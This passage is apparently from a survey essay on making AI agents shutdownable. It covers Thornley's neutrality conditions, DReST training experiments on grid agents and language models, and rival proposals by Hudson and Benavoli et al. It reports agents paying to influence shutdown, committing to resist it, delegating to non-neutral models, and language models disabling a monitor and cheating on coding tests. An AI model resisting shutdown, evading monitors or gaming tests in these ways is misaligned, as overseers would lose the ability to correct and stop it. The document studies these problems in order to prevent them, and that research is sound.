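This follows from ordinary expected utility if the customer is indifferent between the flavours, but it is less obvious if the customer is undecided. One of their utility functions might value pistachio at $10 more than vanilla, and on that function a better chance of pistachio could be worth a dollar. The unanimity rule then lets the customer pay, just as it lets the agent in the button example interfere. ILPACS forbids both, so it is the condition that separates Thornley's agents from those described by sets of utility functions.

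Thornley claims that ILPACS holds for gaps as well as for indifference, and gives two further reasons to expect it of competent agents. The first is that it would be strange to spin the wheel when free to choose a flavour but to bribe the seller when forced to spin. The second is that training should discourage costly shifts. If a coffee-fetching robot chooses at random between two identical cups because its user doesn't mind which one it brings, training would penalise it for spending the user's money to make one cup more likely. The second reason is more useful for predicting what a trained agent will do, since it doesn't depend on whether an undecided person would be irrational to pay. But it concerns cases where the user has no preference, and a user may well care how long an agent keeps working.

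POSL and ILPACS imply Neutrality, which Thornley earlier called Timestep Dominance. Two same-length lotteries, X and Y, can each be divided into one part for each length. By POSL, the agent has no preference between parts of different lengths. If X is at least as good as Y for every length and better for at least one, ILPACS implies that the agent prefers X. A neutral agent therefore never accepts a worse result at some length merely to change how likely each length is.

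Two further conditions turn this into a result about shutdown. The first, Maximality, is one of the earlier rules for choosing, and it extends the result from pairs of options to larger menus. In Thornley's version, the agent chooses at random among the options the rule allows. The second, Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), requires that for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. Wherever ReSIC is true, an agent that satisfies Neutrality and Maximality never resists shutdown.

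Thornley thinks ReSIC is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. One exception is a neutral agent that cares only about making paperclips and builds a factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that was the best site. Another is an agent that treats having resisted and survived as evidence of its power. It would then expect to make more paperclips in a long run after resisting than in an equally long run after allowing shutdown, so comparing runs of equal length would no longer favour allowing shutdown. Thornley expects the first kind of resistance to be accidental, and the second to use few resources and be easy to notice.

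### Keeping a neutral agent useful

Neutrality does not determine what an agent should choose when one option is better if it shuts down early and another is better if it keeps running. Such choices are common. In Thornley's example, one action earns the user $1 now and nothing later. Another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running, which is 99 percent likely.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each length l, the agent's preferences over lotteries that contain only that length satisfy the usual axioms, including completeness, so a utility function u_l represents them. For two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

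Σ_l u_l(X_l) > Σ_l u_l(Y_l)

where X_l is what X gives if the length is l. Expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out.

The sum makes sense only if the utility functions share a scale, and Thornley sets one with a condition called the Ramsey Yardstick. Suppose one coin toss gives either a short run with $1 or a long run with $0, and another gives either a short run with $0 or a long run with $1. If the agent is indifferent between the two tosses, an extra dollar has the same utility in a short run as in a long one. A developer can choose the exchange rate between dollars in short runs and dollars in long runs by training the agent to be indifferent between a particular pair of tosses. A rate that gives more weight to dollars in long runs makes the agent act as though long runs were more likely.

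The investment case shows how the proof works when a dollar counts equally in short and long runs. The investment is (0, 3), because it yields $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one, and the other action is (1, 1).

1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to a coin toss between a short run worth $0 and a long run worth $2.50.
2. By the Ramsey Yardstick, it is indifferent between that toss and one that yields $1.25 in either length.
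3. By Neutrality again, it prefers the second toss to (1, 1).
4. By transitivity, it prefers the investment.

With more than two lengths, the proof needs a further condition to make the swap in step 2 while leaving the other lengths unchanged. Thornley calls it Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries (IBIL). If two lotteries agree on the probability of each length, the agent must be indifferent between them if and only if it is indifferent after the same third lottery is mixed into both.

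An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it shuts down, although its beliefs about this can be accurate. It makes investments and takes care of its equipment, but spends nothing on staying switched on. It can also be reckless. It would steal $2 instead of earning $1 honestly, even if stealing made an early shutdown almost certain and cost it $100 that it would probably have received later. Thornley replies that people can shut down such an agent and retrain it to care about not stealing.

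Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries, which on Thornley's account are the only options it faces after deployment. Gaps remain between lotteries with different possible lengths, but the agent faces those choices mainly in training. The gaps are meant to make it ignore the probability of each length later. This partly answers the worry, from the debate over Petersen's rule, that an agent's choices might stop revealing its gaps. A neutral agent's choices do not need to reveal a gap between allowing and resisting shutdown, because the agent should reliably allow shutdown.

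### Neutrality and the independence axiom

Every derivation of a set of probability–utility pairs in the earlier sections relied on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change the preference between them. Thornley uses an example to show that neutral agents violate it. The button example leads to the same conclusion, and the calculations in the rest of this discussion are new and do not appear in Thornley's paper.

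Let Z be a lottery that gives equal chances of a short run worth 20 and a long run worth 0. A fair coin flip determines whether the agent gets Z or one of the two original options. The table gives the average payoff for each run length.

| | Average payoff if short | Average payoff if long |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 10 |
| Interfere | 9 | 9 |
| Coin toss between Leave and Z | 15 | 5 |
| Coin toss between Interfere and Z | 18.2 | 5.8 |

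A neutral agent prefers Leave to Interfere. But it prefers the toss with Interfere to the toss with Leave, because the toss with Interfere has a higher average payoff at each length, although its overall average is lower (9.5 compared with 10). This reversal violates Independence.

This pattern is an example of Simpson's paradox. Interfering moves most of the middling payoffs from short runs to long ones. Most of the remaining short runs come from Z and are worth 20, so the average for short runs rises. The average for long runs also rises, because the other long runs are worth nothing. Interfering doesn't increase any individual payoff, but only changes whether some of them come from short or long runs.

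The example also shows that ILPACS can require an agent to have contradictory preferences. By the Ramsey Yardstick, an agent that values payoffs equally in both lengths is indifferent between Leave and Z, since each option's two payoffs add up to 20. If we divide each toss by how the coin lands, ILPACS requires the agent to prefer the toss with Leave, because it has no preference between Leave and Z and prefers Leave to Interfere. But if we divide the same tosses by length, ILPACS requires it to prefer the toss with Interfere.

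The condition therefore cannot hold for every way of dividing a lottery into parts. Restricting it to divisions by length removes this conflict and still yields Neutrality. But the ice cream example supports the restricted condition less strongly, because the intuition about flavours doesn't explain why the condition should apply only to divisions by length.

IBIL needs a similar restriction. The agent is indifferent between Leave and Z, which give both lengths the same chances. If we mix each evenly with a short run worth 0, the mixture with Leave averages 3.3 in short runs and 10 in long runs, while the mixture with Z averages 6.7 and 0. Under Neutrality+, the agent prefers the mixture with Leave, but IBIL requires indifference. The proof of Neutrality+ uses IBIL only when the third lottery has none of the lengths being compared, and the conflict does not arise in that case.

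So Neutrality can be a consistent rule, but a set of expected-utility functions with the unanimity rule cannot describe an agent that follows it. The agent's gaps between lengths resemble the gaps in earlier sections, but it combines them with chances differently. A developer who wants neutrality cannot assume that an agent with these gaps will also be neutral, and may have to train and test for neutrality separately.

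The violation of independence also affects planning. Suppose the agent can decide, before the coin lands, whether to commit to interfering if it gets the button choice instead of Z. It prefers to commit, even though it would prefer to leave the button alone once it faced that choice. Thornley calls this behaviour "managing the news" and gives the example of an agent that builds a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. Thornley replies that commitments take resources, and that a neutral agent would make them in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people are likely to notice. In the button example, the commitment would have to reduce the agent's payoff by about 2 units in every run to deter an agent that satisfies Neutrality+.

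### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a way to train for POST. Their method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays an agent less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. The agent plays a series of short games in the same environment, in which it collects coins before it shuts down. In game number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

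λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier games in the series had the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. The last term, m, is the most coin value that the agent could collect in a game of that length. Dividing by m means that a perfect short game and a perfect long game earn the same reward before the discount.

With λ at 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has played ten short games in a row would have its reward multiplied by 0.59 if the next game is short and by 1.69 if it is long. An agent that remembered earlier games could alternate between the lengths. The experimenters prevent this by making every game look the same to the agent, so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of two or more games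 gives every length an equal chance and collects as much as possible within each.

They measure these two properties separately:

neutrality = −Σ_l Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

usefulness = Σ_l Pr(l) × (expected coins in games of length l) / (most coins possible in games of length l)

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality ranges from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

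In the first experiment, the agents moved around small grids that contained coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. In the main grid, a game lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button, and the best available coin was worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues used a simple learning algorithm that stores a separate policy for each situation, and trained each agent for 131,072 games. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and did not need many more games than agents given an ordinary reward for coins. But because each agent trained in only one grid, the experiment could not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones.

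Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids, used 96 more to choose the training settings, and tested the agents on 200 grids with new designs. The baseline agents were rewarded with the full value of each coin, with no discount for repeating a length. The DReST agents scored about 0.74 on usefulness with both learning algorithms, and 0.75 with one and 0.77 with the other on neutrality. An agent that split its choices the same way in every grid would score 0.75 on neutrality if it chose one length about 79 percent of the time, so the DReST agents were well short of an even split.

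The DReST agents were also 11 and 18 percent more useful on the new grids than the baseline agents. Cullen and colleagues had not trained for this and suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The comparison depends on their definition of usefulness. In one grid, the best coin is worth 2 in a short game and 4 in a long one. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while a perfect DReST agent averages 3, yet both score 1 on usefulness. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long game can make this loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised them would violate POST.

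### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of grids, and it reached maximum usefulness and a neutrality of 0.96. The team later trained two open models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts each. Every prompt offered a good and a bad short option and a good and a bad long option. The team then tested each model on 500 prompts about new kinds of task.

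| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long option | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The last two rows come from another 500 prompts with the same structure as the button example. The model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score for each length of run. Doing so raised its expected score overall. Training had included only choices whose results were certain, so these prompts tested whether POST leads to Neutrality in practice.

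The results give the prediction some support. A model that had only learned to choose at random between things it couldn't rank would have given something up to interfere with shutdown about half the time. Qwen's probability of doing so fell from above one half to well below it, and Llama's, which was already below one half, fell further. But a neutral agent would never do this, and the models' probabilities were still between a fifth and a third. They would interfere often if they sampled their answers, though almost never if they always took their most likely option.

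The experimenters also ran control prompts to test what the models had learned. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score for each length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference to the score, and leaned slightly against it when it lowered both the overall score and the score for each length. This roughly matches the pattern expected under Neutrality, but is much weaker. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so made no difference to the score or improved it for each length, so it may have learned a general aversion to changing the time of shutdown. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, the prompts explicitly described influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown. Training reduced how often the model did this from 91 to 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from choosing randomly between two options.

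## Judging whether a trained agent has the gaps it needs

To check whether training for POST has worked, an assessor can repeatedly offer the agent the same choice between a short run and a long one. If the agent picks each some of the time, it may have a preferential gap between the two lengths. It may instead be indifferent between these two runs, in which case a slightly better long run would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Or it may have learned to answer at random whenever a question mentions how long it will run.

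### What repeated choices can show

An average across questions can hide firm preferences. A model that always takes the long run in half of the questions and always takes the short run in the other half averages 50 percent, but it never varies its answer to any one question. The assessor therefore has to measure variation within each question. With 100 repetitions of a question, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a slight lean towards long runs is easy to miss.

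The result also depends on how the developer runs the model. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and the developer can either sample an answer from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. On Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference only if it would sometimes choose each option. A model that gives the long run a probability of 0.49 meets this condition when its answers are sampled, but it takes the short run every time when the developer always uses the most likely answer. The test should use the same setting the model will be used with.

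Some agents with gaps would not vary their choices. Thornley mentions a rival view, held by Bewley and Wentworth among others, on which an agent with no preference keeps the status quo. An assessor can detect such an agent by changing which option is the default. This matters for shutdown because an agent that treated staying on as the status quo would keep running whenever it could not rank the alternatives.

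The small-improvement test can separate a gap from indifference, but only if the agent notices the improvement. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish limited discernment, where an agent has one utility function but cannot detect small differences, from true incomparability, where it has several utility functions that disagree. In one of their models of limited discernment, random errors disturb the agent's utilities, and it chooses the better of two options with probability

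Φ(d / (√2 σ))

where d is the difference in utility, σ is the size of the errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula with σ = 1 and compares the result with what other agents would do. Each entry is the chance that the agent takes the short run after the assessor improves it.

| Agent | No improvement | 1 unit better | 4 units better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, notices every difference | Mixed | 100% | 100% |
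| Indifferent, with random errors | 50% | 76% | 99.8% |
| Gap that a large improvement closes | Mixed | Mixed | 100% |
| Gap of the kind POST requires | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Habit of answering at random | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

The third row describes most human gaps. Thornley's example is a person who cannot rank pistachio ice cream against mint with chocolate chips, but who would take the pistachio if the seller put raisins in the mint. POST requires a gap that no improvement or worsening can close, however large, so the assessor has to try large changes on both sides. The assessor should also offer the agent choices between runs of equal length. If improvements don't change the agent's choices in that case either, it is probably ignoring the payoffs.

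The improvement test cannot distinguish the last two rows, and Thornley's definition treats them as the same, since it defines lacking a preference as choosing at random. An assessor can tell them apart by offering to make a long run more likely if the agent gives something up. A neutral agent always refuses this offer, but the language models that Cullen and colleagues trained still accepted it too often to count as neutral. An assessor can also replace run length with another feature that the agent should care about, such as the quality of its work. If the agent still chooses at random, it has learned a much broader habit than its developer wanted.

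### Why the source of a gap matters

An agent may be unable to rank shutting down against staying on because it does not know which would serve its goals better. Suppose it wants its user to earn as much as possible, and a second agent will take over if it shuts down. Its probability that it would do better than the second agent ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Staying on is better at 0.7 and shutting down is better at 0.3, so the agent has no preference. A slight improvement to either option does not give it one, so it would pass a small-improvement test. Then it reads the second agent's record, its range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.7, and it prefers to stay on.

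A gap in values does not depend on this kind of ignorance. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a short run and a long run even when it knows everything that happens in both. Shutdown proposals need gaps in values because an agent's ignorance usually shrinks as it becomes more capable, although new evidence doesn't always make a credence more precise and values can change too. To check for gaps in values, the assessor can state the result of each run in full, as Cullen and colleagues did in their training prompts, or give the agent more evidence and ask again.

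A well-known alternative to Thornley's proposal has the same weakness. In Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the game so that the robot learns the human's utility function from recorded preferences. They prove that deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot if the human makes no mistakes, but a robot with no uncertainty never defers if the human sometimes makes mistakes.

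Suppose, for example, that a robot can take an action worth either 1 or −1, do nothing, which is worth 0, or defer to a human who makes the right decision 90 percent of the time. If the robot gives the good result a probability of 0.5, acting is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 0.4, so it defers. If evidence raises that probability to 0.95, acting is worth 0.90 and deferring 0.85, so it acts without asking. This robot has a single probability instead of an imprecise credence, but here too evidence removes its reason to accept supervision.

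### Acting on a tiny chance of staying on

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's approach treats very small probabilities of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. Hudson argues that this can make an agent perform worse and falls short of making it corrigible. A corrigible agent, in Hudson's sense, has no incentive to avoid changes to its goals, including shutdown, that people request through designated channels.

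Neutrality+ ignores the probability of a long run, which can lead an agent to make bad choices. In Thornley's own investment example, it selects an investment that pays $3, but only in a long run, over a sure $1. This is sensible when the agent is 99 percent likely to keep running. But suppose people are about to shut the agent down, and it has only a 0.1 percent chance of a long run. The investment is now worth $0.003 on average, yet the agent still chooses it over the sure $1.

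The developer could try to correct this by changing the exchange rate between dollars in short and long runs. If dollars in long runs counted for less than half as much, the agent would take the sure $1. But it would then also refuse the investment when it was 99 percent likely to keep running. No fixed rate gives sensible choices in both cases. The developer could instead train the agent to care less about later earnings after a shutdown warning. But among runs of equal length, the agent would then prefer those without a warning, and might pay to avoid hearing one.

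Hudson's point about performance therefore seems right. The point about corrigibility is harder to assess, because Thornley measures a run's length up to when the agent receives the shutdown signal. Before then, a neutral agent may invest in a future it is unlikely to have, but it will not use resources to make that future more likely. Its projects could still block a shutdown by accident, and Thornley recommends several ways to shut the agent down so that it is unlikely to block all of them. Neutrality does not guarantee that the agent will stop after it receives the signal, so an assessor has to test for this directly.

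### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is hard in the cases that matter most, where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. A shutdown request should also raise the agent's estimate of the chance that carrying on will end badly. The agent may then want to shut down even if it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

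This works only if the agent shares the concerns of the people making the request. An agent that cares only about paperclips learns from the request that people dislike its plans, but that gives it no reason to expect those plans to produce fewer paperclips. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of full alignment and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They therefore disagree about how likely the first two defences are to fail together, and neither estimates that probability.

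Thorstad's other criticism is that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. A neutral agent reasons like a tax dodger who argues that they will be richer if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Suppose a short run is worth 10 and a long run 100, and each has a probability of 0.5. The agent could give up one unit to write a report showing its supervisors that the work is worth continuing. This would raise the probability of a long run to 0.9 and the average value from 55 to 90, even after subtracting that unit. A neutral agent wouldn't write the report, because it would end up with one unit less whether the run was short or long. For the same reason, it wouldn't threaten its supervisors if that also took one unit. Thornley notes that an agent averse to resisting shutdown would have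 to distinguish satisfying a user from manipulating one, which depends on complex human preferences. POST is simpler because it doesn't draw this distinction, but it therefore also removes an honest reason for doing good work.

Developers can recover some of this loss by training the agent to value accurate reports among runs of equal length, and supervisors who find the work useful can leave the agent running. The loss remains where only the agent knows that continuing would be worthwhile. It would be small for an agent whose supervisors review its work every day, and larger for one that runs unattended for months.

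### Whether neutrality lasts

Later training could remove the gaps. Thornley points out that developers often train agents in environments where the agent can always tell its current state. In such environments, at least one optimal policy never chooses at random. DReST training avoids this only by hiding the agent's earlier choices from it. If a developer then trains the agent on ordinary tasks in which longer runs earn more, the reward will favour taking the long run every time. This complicates Thornley's plan, which relies on retraining to correct a neutral agent's other faults. Developers may have to include POST training in every later round, and assessors should test the final agent.

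An agent might also change itself, for example by completing its preferences to guard against money pumps. Thornley replies that an agent trained to keep to its plans has no need to do this. Neutrality also discourages some changes. An agent that rewrites itself to resist shutdown uses up resources and gains only a different probability of each trajectory length. The exception is the kind of conditional commitment that Thornley calls managing the news, which a neutral agent may still make if doing so takes few enough resources.

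Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an adversary might have altered, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi also shows that certification is feasible over a limited number of steps, so an assessor can at most hope for guarantees that cover a fixed period.

Successor agents raise a similar problem. Thornley argues that a neutral agent can easily copy itself, and that the copies will be neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would have to set up a training process that people could notice, and it would have its own trouble getting the new agent to do what it wants. It also wouldn't give anything up to hide the attempt merely to avoid an early shutdown. But this argument doesn't cover an easier option, which is for an agent with internet access to hand part of its work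 to an existing model that nobody has trained to be neutral. An assessor should therefore check which other systems the agent can start or instruct.

Hudson proposes a method that deals with successors and self-modification without using gaps. It has three steps:

1. The developer lets the agent refuse any update, including shutdown, at no cost. The agent then has no reason to pay to prevent one.
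2. A new goal scores each action as if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it does.
3. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose that under the original goal, a direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. Under the new goal, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown is worth 10 plus the bonus, the highest score available. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by altering its own goal. An extended version penalises creating agents that would not accept updates. This version assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on a goal that would make it reject updates, but that would miss an agent that delegates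 to an existing model.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their prompts. The models were given coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 percent of cases under the original goal and in 1 percent under the new one. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, so the method made them accept oversight without making them honest. Hudson's agent has an ordinary reward function and complete preferences, so gaps are not the only possible way to remove an agent's reason to resist. Both methods give the agent a reason not to interfere with shutdown only if interfering has at least some downside for it.

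### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

Benavoli and colleagues also use incomplete preferences, but they place the gaps in the human's preferences instead of the agent's. Their robot tries to satisfy a human who may have several competing utility functions. In their customer-service example, an employee deciding on a refund must consider both the money and the company's returns policy. If the employee has to choose between options they cannot rank, they may weigh the two differently each time and so reverse their choice.

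These reversals look like mistakes to a robot that assumes a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under one model of how the weights vary, the pattern closely matches random error, with larger apparent errors where the two utility functions disagree. The earlier result about mistaken humans then applies, so a robot with no uncertainty will never defer to this person, even though the person is fully rational.

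If the human is rational and can report that two options are incomparable, deferring is never dominated. This means that no other action is better by the robot's dominance test, but the robot may still be unable to rank deferring against acting alone. The result also assumes that the human keeps the status quo unless the robot's proposal is better. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is dominated even when the human can report gaps. Recording people's gaps therefore removes one false reason for a robot to bypass them, but the robot still needs to be uncertain about what they want.

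Benavoli and colleagues handle shutdown itself without gaps. They require that the robot never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered, that it never causes one the human has not ordered, and that its preferences about the task are independent of its preferences about shutdown. The third requirement implies that total utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that such a utility can meet the first two requirements in every case only if the shutdown part depends on the human's current instruction. That part must add more utility for obeying than the robot could gain on the task by disobeying.

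A fixed bonus fails when tasks accumulate. If disobeying can gain at most 10 on one task, a bonus of 11 is enough for that task but not for three such tasks in a row, where the robot could gain 30. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot could no longer choose between ways of doing its task. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options lexically. The robot first compares them by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. (Nayebi's design gets a similar ordering from finite weights, by limiting how much the task can contribute.)

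A robot with lexical priorities violates the continuity axioms behind the sets of probability–utility pairs, as did the agent that used the colour of a banknote only to break ties. This becomes a practical problem when outcomes are uncertain. If every action slightly changes the chance that a shutdown will fail, ties almost never occur, and the robot ignores its task to make obedience a tiny bit more likely. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which could forbid a robot from driving. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. That helps after the robot has stopped, but its actions would still differ slightly in the chance that it will stop.

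Benavoli and colleagues' model avoids the problem because the robot chooses whether to obey. The human also gives the instruction before the robot moves, so the robot cannot influence whether the instruction comes. This setup leaves out much of what makes Thornley's version of the problem difficult. Benavoli and colleagues also assume a robot that already aims to satisfy human preferences, while POST is meant to work when training has failed to produce such a robot. They leave how to build the lexical ordering into a real system to future work.

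### How complete language models' preferences are

Ordinary training gives language models little opportunity to learn gaps. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect human preferences by making people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Developers then train a reward model on these choices and use it to adjust the language model. A reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks every pair of answers, including pairs that people could not rank.

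Hudson cites *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) to support the view that models are becoming more coherent agents as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. They found that more capable models chose more decisively, and treated this as a sign of more complete preferences. But a forced choice can't reveal a gap directly. Many of Nielsen and Rigotti's human subjects said they could not rank some pairs of gambles, yet picked one from each pair when they had to. A decisive model may likewise be applying a consistent rule to options it has no other basis for ranking. To find out, an experimenter would have to let the model decline to rank two outcomes, then improve one of them and see whether the model still declines.

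Measurements of choices between run lengths are more directly relevant to shutdown. Before POST training, the Qwen model that Cullen and colleagues tested almost always chose the long options, which looks like a firm preference for longer runs. The Llama model varied its choices much more, but this could reflect a gap, near-indifference or noise. Both models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable ones. But they suggest that developers can't expect a model to have the gaps that POST requires without training it to have them.

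An assessor also cannot infer such gaps from obedience, because a model could stop on request while still preferring longer runs. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that models usually stop when a verified operator tells them to, though the failure rate varies with the model and setting.
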